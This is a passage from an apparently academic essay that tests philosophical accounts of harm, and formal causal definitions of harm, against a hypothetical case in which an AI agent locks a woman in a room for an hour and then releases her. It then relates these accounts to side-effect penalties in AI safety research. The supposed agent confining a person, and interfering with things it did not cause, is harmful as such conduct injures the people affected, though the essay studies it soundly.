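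In two further versions of the case, the building's owner compensates Ann by apologising at seven that evening and taking her out to dinner, which improves the hour by 15 points in one version and 20 in the other. She would not have had the dinner if the agent had left the door alone.

| Ann's day | Total welfare | Overall harm | Pro tanto harm | Harm in the final hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free throughout | 100 | none | none | none |
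| Locked in for an hour | 85 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Locked in, then a dinner worth 15 | 100 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Locked in, then a dinner worth 20 | 105 | −5 (a benefit) | 15 | 0 |

Like any payment, the dinner changes only the overall harm, and only because the locked door led to it. If Ann would have had the dinner anyway, it would add 15 to both days, and the overall harm would still be 15.

On the lifetime version, overall harm depends on the whole of Ann's life. If the dinner is going to happen, locking her in was never overall harmful, even at half past two when she was banging on the door. This is the no-harm claim, but it holds only for overall harm. The third row is therefore not an example of the cancelled-harm claim, because there was no overall harm at three o'clock that could go away at seven. To defend the cancelled-harm claim, someone would have to start from the pro tanto harm and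 explain why those 15 points stop counting. Whether compensation can justify what the agent did is a separate question.

### Two definitions for machines

A computer can apply the account only if someone specifies what would have happened otherwise. Two groups did this in 2022 using structural causal models, in which a function computes each variable's value from the values of its causes and some background factors. To find what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, one keeps the background factors the same, changes the action and recomputes every variable that depends on it.

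Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure the harm of an action against a default action. If the agent took action a in circumstances x and the outcome was y, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here ā is the default action, U is the utility of the person affected, and the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default might have produced. For each outcome, we take how much better off the person would have been, or 0 if they would have been no better off, and weight it by that outcome's probability given what actually happened. Benefit is defined in the same way, with the two utilities swapped.

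The paper's main example compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80 per cent of patients survive, because half of the 40 per cent whom treatment 1 doesn't cure recover on their own. But treatment 1 kills nobody, while half of the patients killed by treatment 2, or 10 per cent of all patients, would have recovered without treatment. Taking "no treatment" as the default, the expected harm is therefore 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

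Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected utility over the default always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. For treatment 1 that is 0.3 − 0, and for treatment 2 it is 0.4 − 0.1. An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between the two, so they suggest subtracting the expected harm a second time, multiplied by a factor λ that sets how averse to harm the agent is. With any λ above 0, the agent prefers treatment 1. In their analysis of trial data on the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90 per cent and the drug's effect by 2 per cent.

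They also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a reward that depends only on what happens, and not on what would have happened otherwise, will favour needlessly harmful actions in some changed environment, even if the agent retrains there. An example is a reward that deducts one point for every ten minutes Ann spends behind a locked door. The agent would lose the same six points if a power cut had jammed the door and the agent had played no part in confining her.

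Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead of a default action. Their models contain a single outcome variable, into which the modeller packs everything that matters about how things turned out, and each of its values has a utility between 0 and 1. An event harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The actual outcome has a lower utility than the default.
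- The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is strict if, in addition, the alternative would not in fact have led to something even worse. Harm and strict harm differ because the test for causation allows one to change the event while holding some other facts as they actually were.

In their example, a self-driving car comes upon a stationary car on a highway. The cars will collide in eight seconds, and the system assumes that Bob, the driver, needs ten seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence, which injures him. They assign a utility of 0.5 to the injury, 0 to the worse crash that would have followed from doing nothing, and 1, the default utility, to no injury. If we hold fixed the fact that the two cars never collided, Bob would have been unhurt if his car hadn't steered into the fence, so steering into it harmed him.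 The harm was not strict, because doing nothing would actually have led to the worse crash. Bob replies that he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that option and he is right about his driving, the harm is strict.

### What the outcome variable has to record

Under both definitions, whether an undone harm counts depends on how the modeller describes the outcome. If the outcome is where Ann is at five past three and whether her door opens, her utility is the same whether or not the agent locked her in. The harm is then 0 in Richens and colleagues' formula, and Beckers and colleagues' first condition fails because her utility is no lower than the default. If the outcome is instead the list of her ten hourly welfare figures, with their sum as the utility and the free day as the default, the formula gives a harm of 15 and both of Beckers and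 colleagues' conditions hold.

The mathematics gives no reason to prefer either description. A modeller who wants a temporary harm to count has to include it in the outcome, because recording only the final state assumes the no-harm claim before any calculation.

Compensation raises a further difficulty because it can offset a harm in the total even when the outcome variable recorded that harm. Richens and colleagues give the example of a thief who hacks a man's credit card and takes K dollars. A colleague sees it happen and gives the victim K dollars, so he ends with the one dollar he started with. Richens and colleagues think that one person's kindness should not by default cancel the harm another person did, not least because we may want to punish the thief in proportion to that harm.

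Their solution is to measure harm along only some causal paths. If the colleague's gift is held fixed and only the theft is removed, the man would have 1 + K dollars, so the path-specific harm is K. Beckers and colleagues' definition does not easily give this result. The natural default is one dollar, and since the man has one dollar, nothing harmed him. To get a harm of K, the modeller would have to set the default at 1 + K or more, which means raising it as the amount stolen increases.

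We can treat Ann's dinner the same way. With the dinner but without the locked door, her day would have been worth 115 instead of 100, or 120 instead of 105 with the better dinner. The path-specific harm is 15 in both cases, which matches the pro tanto harm in the table.

But this doesn't help if the outcome includes only whether the door is open. If we keep the agent's unlocking at three but remove the locking at two, the door is open at five past three, as it actually was, so the harm is still 0. A payment adds to whatever money a person already has, so holding it fixed reveals the loss it made up for. Opening a door that is already open changes nothing, so a harm undone by restoring a state is easier to miss than one compensated with money.

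Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, turn the same idea on the agent's own beliefs. They suppose that an agent chooses as if it had a causal model of the world, and define the counterfactual harm gap as

Ω(d₁, d₀, c) = E[max{0, Y(d₀) − Y(d₁)} | c]

where d₁ is the decision the agent is considering, d₀ is a baseline decision, c is the context, and the average is over the agent's model, which may differ from reality. Y is a utility that can only be 0 or 1. The gap is thus the probability, by the agent's lights, that things would go well under the baseline and badly under its decision.

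They find that if the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where we watch it, an outside observer can use its behaviour to put bounds on the gap, but not to determine it exactly. An observer can learn less about a similar measure of unfairness, because an agent that believes itself perfectly fair could have produced any behaviour we might see.

The gap has the same problem as outcomes, and another of its own. If Y is 1 whenever Ann is free at the end of the day, an agent that is certain to release her by then has a gap of 0. If Y is 1 only when she is free all day, the gap is 1 whether the agent holds her for a minute or for nine hours, because a utility with two values can't show how long something lasted. Y is also the agent's own target, so the gap measures harm to Ann only if that target tracks how she is doing.

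### Pre-emption

Philosophers have found many cases where the counterfactual account seems to give the wrong answer. In the most discussed kind, a harmful event prevents another that would have been as bad or worse. Bradley gives the example of Batman, who dies of a heart attack a moment before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so the heart attack made him no worse off, yet it seems absurd to deny that it harmed him.

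Hanna replies that the heart attack was pro tanto harmful but not overall harmful. It caused pain, and it was one of several events that together deprived Batman of his future. This reply seems right to me for this case, but Hanna accepts that it doesn't handle a case from the philosopher Alastair Norcross.

In one case, a basketball coach named Knight chokes a philosopher named Phil in a rage. Knight has been to anger management classes, and without them he would have torn Phil apart. On the counterfactual account, the choking benefited Phil.

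The same thing can happen to Ann. Suppose that if the agent hadn't chosen the one-hour plan, it would have followed a second plan and locked her in for three hours. Her day would then have been worth 55, so being locked in for one hour left her 30 points better off than she would have been.

Hanna changes the comparison for free acts. On Hanna's view, we should ask how Phil would have fared if Knight had not freely done anything of that type, and we should classify the act by the intention that most basically explains it, which was to hurt Phil. Without that intention, Knight would have left him alone. Hanna keeps the old comparison for mere events, and accepts that if Knight had almost no control over himself, choking Phil really was better for Phil. So on this view we would have to settle whether software acts freely before we could tell whether it harmed or benefited Ann.

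*The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* (Immerman) proposes a simpler comparison, with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. On this account, Knight harmed Phil, and the harm to Ann is 15 again, whatever the second plan was. The proposal also avoids an opposite kind of error. If someone cheers up a sad friend with kind words, and would otherwise have taken her out for a meal that she'd have enjoyed more, the usual account implies that the kind words harmed her, whereas Immerman's implies that they helped, because she is better off than if the person had done nothing.

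Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, reply that the proposal fails when someone does several things at once. An agent that runs a building's doors and carts is always doing several things at once, and it is not obvious whether doing "nothing" means only leaving Ann's door alone or also stopping the carts.

The causal-model definitions handle these cases by holding something fixed, such as the fact that the cannonball did not kill Batman. It is hard to know when to do so. Richens and colleagues compare a thief who takes one dollar from a man, which stops a better thief from taking two, with someone who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal structure. Richens and colleagues hold the second threat fixed for the thief, who therefore counts as having done harm, but not for the shooter, who fired to avert it. Beckers and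 colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom to get the answer they want, and ask for a principled way of choosing what to hold fixed.

For undone harms, pre-emption matters mainly when there is compensation. Averting a threat and buying a dinner both offset the loss in the total, and in both cases holding one thing fixed reveals the loss again. If the agent simply lets Ann out and had no worse backup plan, the harm is still 15 without any of these repairs.

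### Failure to benefit

Batman buys golf clubs to give to Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the counterfactual account seems to imply that Batman harmed him. Most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit Robin.

Hanna accepts part of the conclusion. If Batman really would have handed over the clubs, then he harmed Robin slightly by changing his mind, just as the Joker did by meddling, since both kept the clubs from Robin in the same way. But it doesn't follow that every failure to benefit someone is a harm. If Batman considers giving away the Batmobile and decides against it, the closest world without that decision may be one where the idea never occurred to him, and there he wouldn't have given it away either.

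The formal definitions use a default to decide whether withholding a benefit counts as harm. Richens and colleagues take "no gift" as the default action, so Batman did no harm by keeping the clubs. The case is different for a shop clerk who withholds clubs that Robin has paid for. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a customer who doesn't tip a waiter. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the default utility includes a tip, so the customer harmed the waiter. In much of Europe the default doesn't include one, so the customer did no harm. Norcross draws a more radical conclusion from such cases, that whether an act harms anyone depends on which alternative the conversation makes salient. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against him.

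Little of this threatens the verdict on Ann. Ten of her 15 points come from a good hour she didn't get, but the agent took that hour from her rather than declining to give her one. The objection is stronger once she is locked in. If the default is a locked door, an agent that leaves it shut at three might seem only to be failing to help. But if the default is an open door, each further hour harms her further, and it is hard to see why locking someone in should make the locked door the default.

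De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, thinks that Hanna's defence fails and that the problems of pre-emption and failure to benefit have the same source. When people judge whether something was harmful, they rely on unstated views about well-being, and the counterfactual account is less neutral between those views than its supporters believe. For example, someone who values freedom for its own sake might rate Ann's hour lower than −5, and might not give her a full 10 even if she never noticed the lock.

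Critics also object that if failing to hand over golf clubs can be a harm, harm can't be as morally important as people usually think. Hanna responds that the account explains what makes an event harmful, and that other parts of moral theory have to explain how much a given harm matters. The philosopher Neil Feit has defended the account at greater length by giving harm a more modest role in ethics, but *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) rejects his defence. If Hanna is right, a harm of 15 refutes the no-harm claim for Ann's hour but doesn't settle the threshold claim, because a designer could accept that the harm was 15 points and still think a safety test may ignore it.

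### When there is no fact about what would have happened

The pre-emption and golf club cases are special, but Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student in philosophy at the London School of Economics, thinks the account fails in most ordinary cases too. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) briefly argues that in most standard cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harmful event nor true that they would not have been.

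Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, had reached a related conclusion from physics. If physical processes are as chancy as our best theories suggest, then on the standard approach to counterfactuals, any event's value for a person is indeterminate across a range from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. The account can avoid this result only by ignoring freakish possibilities, which they argue creates other problems.

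This can easily happen without any physics, as in Ann's case. We assumed that her free day would have been worth exactly 100. But she kept stepping into the path of the carts, so with the door open she might have finished her report, or a cart might have hit her. If every way the day could have gone is worth between 90 and 110, we can still say that the locked door harmed her, by between 5 and 25 points. If the range runs from 40 to 110, there may be no answer to whether it harmed her.

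One reply is to settle for probabilities. Hanna allows that even if there is no fact about what someone would freely have done, there may be one about what they would probably have done, in which case some acts are probably harmful. Richens and colleagues' formula can express this. Suppose there was a 90 per cent chance of a free day worth 100 and a 10 per cent chance of an accident that left it worth 40. The expected harm of locking Ann in is then 0.9 × 15, or 13.5, and the expected benefit is 0.1 × 45, or 4.5, so the expected net harm is 9. But the modeller supplies these chances, and a causal model always gives a definite answer because its functions stipulate one. The reply also changes the account, since being probably worse off is a weaker condition than being worse off.

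This objection is the most serious of the three for undone harms. Someone who loses a leg would have been better off if the day had gone almost any other way, so uncertainty about what would have happened rarely changes the verdict. But a loss of 15 points is small compared with the ordinary variation in a person's life, and the longer the period we compare, the more the two courses of events can diverge. Comparing only the hour between two and three would reduce the problem, but it would also leave out the dinner. In a simulated world, unlike in Ann's case, a designer can rerun the episode with the same random numbers and a different first move to see what would have happened.

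## Harm as a loss, an event or a bad condition

Several accounts of harm rely only on facts about how a person actually fares, so they avoid the worry that there may be no truth about what would have happened otherwise. For example, we can know that Ann is worse off at half past two than she was at half past one without knowing how her afternoon would otherwise have gone. These accounts are minority views, but Zhou's 2026 survey for *Philosophy Compass*, *What Harm Means*, reports significant disagreement about what counts as harm.

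We can test the rival accounts of harm on the same figures as before, with 10 for an ordinary hour and −5 for the hour Ann spends behind the locked door.

### Worse off than before

On the temporal comparative account, someone suffers harm if and only if they are worse off than they were before. Ann drops from 10 to −5 at two o'clock, so she suffers a harm of 15 points while the door stays locked. At three she is back at 10 and the harm is over. Zhou (2021) defends this account in *What it means to suffer harm*, while calling it the most unpopular one.

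If harm means being made worse off than before, it still counts as harm when something else would have caused it anyway. In one of Unruh's cases, Al breaks Tim's nose, and Tim is worse off than he was before even though someone else would otherwise have broken it. Ann's harm likewise stays at 15 points even if the agent had a second plan to hold her for three hours. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, discusses a 1927 American lawsuit over two separate fires that joined and burned down a man's house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, but whoever started one of them helped to make the owner worse off than before.

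The standard objection concerns a doctor who gives a dying patient a drug that slows the decline. The patient is worse off after taking the drug than before, so the doctor seems to have harmed her. Unruh answers that the patient does suffer harm, because her health is failing, but that this doesn't mean the doctor harmed her.

A harder case is a patient who is about to recover when a doctor gives him a drug that delays his recovery but never makes him sicker. Unruh points out that he is still worse off than before he fell ill, and that the drug makes this harm more severe by prolonging it. But Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, thinks that an account based only on worsening misses something here. In his example, Bob will get over a cold today unless someone warms the room by a few degrees, which keeps the germs alive for another day. Rabenberg thinks the extra day is itself a harm, so he adds a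 second condition, under which people also suffer harm if something prevents a benefit and they stay badly off as a result. Suppose the agent had meant to open Ann's door at three but kept it shut until four. She would be no worse off at half past three than at half past two, but the second hour would still count, either as more of the same harm (Unruh) or as a further one (Rabenberg).

That repair doesn't work for someone born with a painful condition. She was never better off than she is now, so on the temporal account she suffers no harm, however bad the pain is. The same is true of someone who has spent her whole life behind a locked door.

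The temporal account also leaves out benefits that a person misses out on. Feinberg imagines a model who would have won a million dollars at a beauty pageant if someone hadn't wrongfully detained her. He is sure the detention harmed her, though he thinks it left her no worse off than before. Similarly, if Ann had been perfectly content in her room but had missed a meeting that would have got her a promotion, the account would not count the lost promotion. Perry still prefers to define harm by comparison with the past, but argues that courts should often set compensation by what would have happened without the wrong.

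### Whether the agent gets credit for letting her out

If going from 10 to −5 is a harm, then going from −5 to 10 looks like a benefit of the same size. Rabenberg accepts this in a similar case, where I break your arm while you are unconscious and then restore it. He thinks the first act harms you and the second benefits you. By the same reasoning, the agent harms Ann at two and benefits her at three.

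Scoring the agent on both changes, with −15 for locking the door and +15 for opening it, gives the same result as the end-state comparison, because the rises and falls in her welfare always add up to the difference between the last state and the first.

The sum gives an even stranger result when it includes time. Unruh suggests multiplying the size of a loss by how long it lasts as a rough measure of severity, so a fall from 100 to 50 for ten years is a harm of 500. Ann's locked hour is then a harm of 15. But if we measure her release against that hour, she is 15 points better off for each of the seven hours from three until ten, a benefit of 105. The agent would therefore be credited with a net benefit of 90 for locking her up and releasing her.

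The mistake is in which time counts as "before". Unruh (2024), in *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm*, says that we should usually compare someone with how they were just before they entered the harmful state, although some contexts call for a different time. If we judge the agent's whole intervention, the natural comparison is with Ann just before two. By that comparison, the locked hour is a harm of 15 and her release is a benefit of 0, since it only puts her back where she was.

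Ann is better off at five past three than at five to three, and if a passing colleague had let her out, she would have had reason to be grateful. But the agent was the one keeping the door shut, and every minute it did so made the harm it caused more severe. Opening the door stopped that harm from growing. That is a good reason to open it, and a designer should want the agent to have that reason, but opening the door does not offset any of the harm from the hour Ann spent shut in.

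### Loss of well-being or presence of ill-being

Unruh thinks the temporal account covers only some harms, so she adds a second condition to cover the rest. On her hybrid account, someone suffers harm if and only if their well-being is lower than it was before or they are in ill-being. Well-being is welfare above a neutral level, and ill-being is welfare below it.

Two cases show why Unruh wants both conditions. The person born in pain has lost nothing but is in a state of ill-being. A professor with a very high IQ who takes a drug that lowers it by a few points is still doing well but has lost some well-being. Unruh answers the charge that this is two theories stuck together by arguing that in both cases something has adversely affected the person's actual welfare. Someone who merely misses out on a benefit, like Robin with the golf clubs, is worse off only in comparison with a life he didn't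 lead.

On the simplest reading of the figures, Ann loses 10 points of well-being at two o'clock and acquires 5 points of ill-being, so she meets both conditions. If the hour had been dull rather than frightening, and worth 2 points, she would have lost 8 points of well-being and acquired no ill-being, which would still be a harm. By half past three she meets neither condition.

Unruh warns against adding up the two kinds of harm and benefit, because they are measured from different baselines. Suppose one person's welfare has fallen from 15 to 5 and another's has always been −5. Subtracting the 10 points the first person lost from the 5 that remain also gives −5, but the two people are plainly not equally badly off.

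Carlson, Johansson and Risberg object that the hybrid account implies that the end of any temporary benefit is a harm. In Unruh's simplified version of their case, Cesar's welfare will stay at 0 unless he takes a pill, which raises it to 10 for a while and then leaves it at 1 for good. On the hybrid account, he suffers a harm when he drops from 10 to 1. Since the drop is permanent and the boost was brief, the harm even seems to outweigh the benefit, though taking the pill was obviously a good idea. Ann's dinner with the building's owner raises the same problem. If the dinner makes the hour from seven to eight worth 25, the account implies that she suffers a harm when she returns to 10 at eight.

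In her 2024 reply, Unruh accepts that Cesar suffers a harm when his welfare drops, as he would if it had risen and fallen without the pill. But she denies that the pill harms him. The pill causes only the rise, just as a painkiller doesn't cause the headache that returns when it wears off. When Cesar decides whether to take the pill, he should compare his later welfare of 1 with the 0 he started from. By this reasoning, Ann suffers a harm at eight, but the owner didn't harm her by taking her to dinner.

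Homma (本間, 2026), in *害のハイブリッド説の批判的検討* (a critical examination of the hybrid account), argues that the reply fails. Carlson and colleagues had in mind a pill that causes the whole pattern, including the drop, and the case is easy to rewrite to make that clear. Comparing people with how they were at the time of the act doesn't help either. Suppose Cesar takes a pill when his welfare is 0, good luck then lifts him to 10, and the pill brings him down to 1. The pill surely harmed him, although he is better off than when he took it. The agent could do the same to Ann by setting a timer on her lock at eight in the morning, while she is at the dentist and her welfare is −5. At half past two she would be no worse off than when the agent acted. The comparison has to be with her welfare just before the door locked.

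Homma also doubts that the phrase "adversely affected" unites the two halves of the account. One could use it equally well to unite an arbitrary theory on which people suffer harm when their welfare is below −100 or has fallen by half. Philosophers disagree about what the phrase covers, too. Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, also explain harm by adverse effects on welfare, but unlike Unruh, they count being worse off than one would have been as such an effect.

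Homma's last objection is that the hybrid account often gives no overall verdict. The professor is harmed by losing some intelligence but benefits from still being very intelligent, and Unruh gives no way to weigh the harm against the benefit. Homma thinks this also leaves unsettled whether it is wrong to give someone such a drug. This is a problem for the account, but it doesn't arise during Ann's locked hour. She has no well-being then and her ill-being has gone up, so there is no benefit to weigh against the harm.

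### Being in a bad condition

On non-comparative accounts, someone suffers harm if and only if they are in a bad condition, regardless of what came earlier or what the alternative was. The philosophers Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman defend accounts of this kind.

The main argument for treating harm as a bad condition is about moral urgency. Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, observes that preventing and relieving harm seems to matter more than providing benefits, even when the benefits are larger. This makes sense if harm is a bad condition to be in, but is hard to explain if harming someone only makes them worse off and benefiting them only makes them better off. Someone who hears Ann banging on the door has a reason to let her out that doesn't depend on how good her morning was, or on whether the agent or a lightning strike jammed the lock.

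The two philosophers disagree about which conditions are bad enough to be harms. For Shiffrin, a harm is a condition that seriously clashes with a person's will or cuts them off from it. Being locked in while trying to get out fits this well. Rabenberg objects that mice can suffer harm but probably have no will, and that breaking the arm of a man too depressed to want anything still harms him. Rabenberg also thinks that a child whose parent orders her to stop playing in the mud suffers no harm, even though the order goes against her will.

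Harman lists as harms states that are in some way worse than a healthy bodily state, such as cuts, burns, diseases, pain and premature death. Shiffrin objects that the list gives no reason to limit harm to defects of health. The list also fits Ann's case poorly because it doesn't include confinement, so her hour of confinement is a harm only to the extent that anxiety counts as pain or ill health.

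If Ann works happily and never tries the door, her welfare is 10 throughout, so she suffers no harm on the temporal and hybrid accounts, and nothing on Harman's list applies to her. Whether she is harmed on Shiffrin's account depends on what counts as her will. If her will includes what she would object to if she knew, a reading Rabenberg considers on Shiffrin's behalf, then the unnoticed hour is a harm too.

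The weakness of these accounts is that a person can lose a great deal without ending up in a bad condition. Shiffrin denies that a billionaire is harmed by accidentally losing a thousand dollars, and many people could accept that. It is harder to accept the same about the professor, or about a genius left with average intelligence by a brain injury. The weakness matters to a designer when losses are temporary, because an agent could bring every afternoon in the building down from 10 to 2, day after day, and on these accounts it would harm nobody, since nobody's condition would be bad.

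When the door opens at three, Ann's bad condition ends. On these accounts, the harm therefore ends too, which is why her release is welcome.

### Losing something as an event

Matthew Hanser holds that a harm is something that happens to a person, not a condition they are in. In Rabenberg's summary of this view, the basic kind of harm is losing some amount of a basic good, such as sight or intelligence. Basic goods are roughly those that make many parts of a happy life possible. Being prevented from gaining a basic good is a derivative kind of harm.

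Freedom to move about isn't one of the examples, but it seems to qualify. If so, Ann suffers a harm when the lock turns at two, whether or not she notices. Regaining her freedom at three is a separate event and a benefit, but it doesn't change the fact that she was harmed at two.

Ordinary speech gives the view some support. As Rabenberg notes, "Bob was harmed on his way to the store" means that something happened to Bob on the way, not just that things were going badly for him. The same condition can also result from a harm or a benefit, so we need to know how someone came to be in it to tell whether they were harmed. In Rabenberg's example, your arm has been torn off, and a sorcerer replaces it with one that hurts whenever you raise it. The sorcerer has not harmed you. But if he had first given you a perfect arm and later made it hurt, he would have benefited you and then harmed you, although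 you would have ended up with the same arm.

Duration is awkward for an account of this kind, because Ann loses her freedom at two o'clock whether she gets it back in one hour or nine. Hanser can let the size of a harm depend partly on the state that follows. He can also say that the agent is preventing Ann from regaining her freedom for as long as the door stays shut.

But Rabenberg objects to the claim that prevention is always harmful. Imagine a dying person with a paralysed little finger, who can take either of two pills. One would make the finger perfect but leave her paraplegic. The other would cure everything, except that moving the finger would always hurt slightly. She asks for the second and gets it. This prevents her from having a perfect finger, so it counts as a harm on Hanser's account, which Rabenberg finds incredible.

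*In Defense of the State-Based Account of Harming* (Lee, 2017) argues that the event-based account is at best a version of the state-based account it was meant to replace, because an event counts as suffering a harm only if it causes a harmed state. Ann's case suggests that Lee is at least partly right. If the lock had turned at two and released a second later, she would have lost and regained her freedom, but it would be hard to call that much of a harm. Most of what was bad about the lock turning was the hour without freedom that followed.

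### Causing someone to be worse off

The temporal account describes Ann's state but not who is responsible for it. In *What it means for an event to harm*, Zhou (2024) adds a causal account with a historical baseline, on which an event harms someone if and only if it causes them to be worse off than before. The definition concerns pro tanto harm, so being worse off in some respect is enough. It is compatible with treating harm as either a state or an event.

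The word "causes" handles the case of the doctor who slows a decline, because the illness makes the patient worse and the drug doesn't. It also handles the case of the burned house, if an act can cause something that would have happened anyway. Zhou relies on common-sense judgments about causes and leaves the theory of causation open, so the account is only as clear as those judgments.

Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, offers a counterexample. Someone pushes you out of the way of a car and you skin your knee. The push left you worse off than you were a moment earlier, but Immerman thinks it didn't harm you, because it saved your life. However, Immerman is asking about harm all things considered. Zhou can agree that the push was good for you overall and still count the skinned knee as a pro tanto harm.

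On Zhou's account, the agent harmed Ann because its act at two made her worse off than she was before. This is true regardless of what the agent would have done instead, and nothing that happens at three or at dinner can change it.

### Whether an undone harm is still a harm

If Ann's hour is worth −5, it is a harm while it lasts on nearly every account. The exceptions are the end-state version of the counterfactual account and perhaps Harman's list. So the claim that there was no harm depends on accepting one of those, or on Ann never having minded.

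Most accounts imply that Ann is no longer in a harmed state at half past three, so in that sense the hour is no longer a harm. But it will always be true that the agent harmed her. The cancelled-harm claim doesn't follow from either point. For example, someone who deliberately gave you a headache yesterday is still answerable for it, even though the headache is over.

| Account | Was the locked hour a harm? | Is it still one after her release? |
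|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual comparative | Yes, comparing whole days or hour by hour; no, comparing only the last hour | Her day stays 15 points short, but she is no worse off in any later hour |
| Temporal comparative | Yes, she was worse off than before two | No, she is back at her earlier level |
| Unruh's hybrid | Yes, she lost well-being and suffered ill-being | No, neither condition holds |
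| Shiffrin's non-comparative | Yes, if confinement went against her will | No, the condition has ended |
| Harman's non-comparative | Only if her anxiety counts as pain or ill health | No, the condition has ended |
| Hanser's event-based | Yes, if freedom of movement is a basic good | The loss still happened; regaining her freedom is a separate event |
| Zhou's causal, with a historical baseline | Yes, the agent caused her to be worse off than before | She no longer suffers harm, but the agent did harm her |

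*Verdicts on the locked-room case, with Ann's welfare at −5 during the hour and 10 before and after it.*

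## Which account of harm the penalties assume

A comparative account of harm must specify what to compare a person's condition with and what makes one condition better than another. A side-effect penalty's baseline and deviation measure settle similar questions, so we can ask which account of harm each penalty would amount to if we read it as one.

The starting-state baseline compares the present with the past, as the temporal account does. The inaction baseline compares the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so it is counterfactual and closest to Immerman's version. The stepwise baseline makes the same comparison for one action at a time. None of the baselines corresponds to a non-comparative account. A reward that deducts a point for every minute Ann is frightened would fit those accounts better, since it needs no baseline.

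### The baseline as the point of comparison

Three versions of Ann's afternoon show how much depends on the baseline. Each assumes that the deviation measure can at least distinguish a locked door from an open one.

| What happens | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline, overall or stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| The agent locks the door at the moment when lightning would have jammed it | Penalty | No penalty |
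| Lightning jams the door and the agent does nothing | Penalty | No penalty |
| Ann is already locked in when the agent starts work, and it turns back a caretaker who is coming to free her | No penalty | Penalty |

*The stepwise results assume inaction rollouts.*

The starting-state baseline gets the first case right and the third wrong for the same reasons as the temporal account. In the first, Ann is worse off than before, whatever the lightning would have done. In the third, she is no worse off than when the agent arrived. Under the temporal account, Ann can be harmed in the second case without the agent being to blame, and Zhou's causal version requires the agent to have caused the change. The baseline has no such requirement, so it penalizes the agent for what the weather did. This gives the agent an incentive to prevent or reverse changes it didn't cause, which is why it takes the sushi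 off the belt. The same incentive would make it open Ann's door, which we would welcome, but the baseline doesn't distinguish rescue from interference.

The inaction baseline has the same problem with pre-emption as the counterfactual account. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, when rebels nearby were about to kill everyone in it. The refugees would have died if the drone had done nothing, so a penalty based on the difference in outcomes would be zero. Krakovna and colleagues give a milder example, an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing at any given moment, the car would crash, so it is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Like Immerman's account, though, the baseline ignores the agent's own backup plans.

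The car example also shows that doing nothing can be dangerous. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that even the overall inaction baseline fails if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. A designer could instead use a policy that experts know to be safe, but writing one is slow and not always possible. Krakovna said on AXRP that outside toy worlds it may not even be clear what doing nothing is. Johansson and Risberg make much the same complaint about Immerman's account.

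Failures to benefit cause the opposite problem, because if inaction is the standard, an agent that does nothing can never do harm. Beckers and colleagues raise a general version of this objection to the definition by Richens and colleagues, which implies that taking the default action never harms anyone. Suppose a doctor prescribes the usual drug and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. The doctor harmed the patient, but if prescribing that drug is the default, the formula gives a harm of 0.

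Richens and colleagues would choose a different default. They judge whether a treatment harmed someone by comparing it with no treatment, even if the doctor was following the guidelines. If a doctor neglects a duty to treat a patient, they compare the neglect with the treatment the doctor should have given, whereas a passer-by with no such duty does no harm by walking on. These verdicts seem right, but they depend on who has a duty to whom. A side-effect baseline follows the same rule all afternoon, even though the agent has a duty to open the door for Ann once it has locked her in.

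There may also be no single fact about what inaction would have led to. In Krakovna's example on AXRP, a person has a 10 per cent chance of walking in and eating the sushi. We want the agent to leave the dish alone either way, but an average of the two possibilities matches neither. She suggested fixing the random numbers in the simulation, which picks out one course of events, but called this unsatisfying because it was unclear how to do it in the real world. Lindner and colleagues favour an older proposal, which compares the probability of each outcome given what the agent did with its probability under the baseline. This is close to Hanna's reply to the same difficulty and has the same drawback.

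### What the deviation measure compares

Krakovna and colleagues write relative reachability and attainable utility as cases of one formula:

d = Σₓ wₓ f(Vₓ(s′ₜ) − Vₓ(sₜ))

Each x is a source of value, such as a state to reach or a goal to pursue. Vₓ measures how good a situation is by that standard, wₓ is a weight, and f counts either losses alone or both losses and gains. If the only source of value is the welfare of the person affected, and f counts only losses, the formula has the same form as Richens and colleagues' definition of harm. A side-effect penalty could therefore be a simple counterfactual account of harm if V measured the right thing.

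In the standard penalties, V measures how well the agent itself could reach states or goals. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, criticize the earlier work for considering only the agent's own future abilities. The penalty for locking Ann in was only 0.005 because the agent can reopen the door in one step, but Ann can't open it at all. If we compute relative reachability from what she could do by herself, the penalty is 0.5, a hundred times larger. It stays at 0.5 when the reachability discount is 1, while the penalty based on the agent's abilities falls to 0.

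An agent can also lose options permanently without harming anyone, as when it snaps its only key to an empty cupboard.

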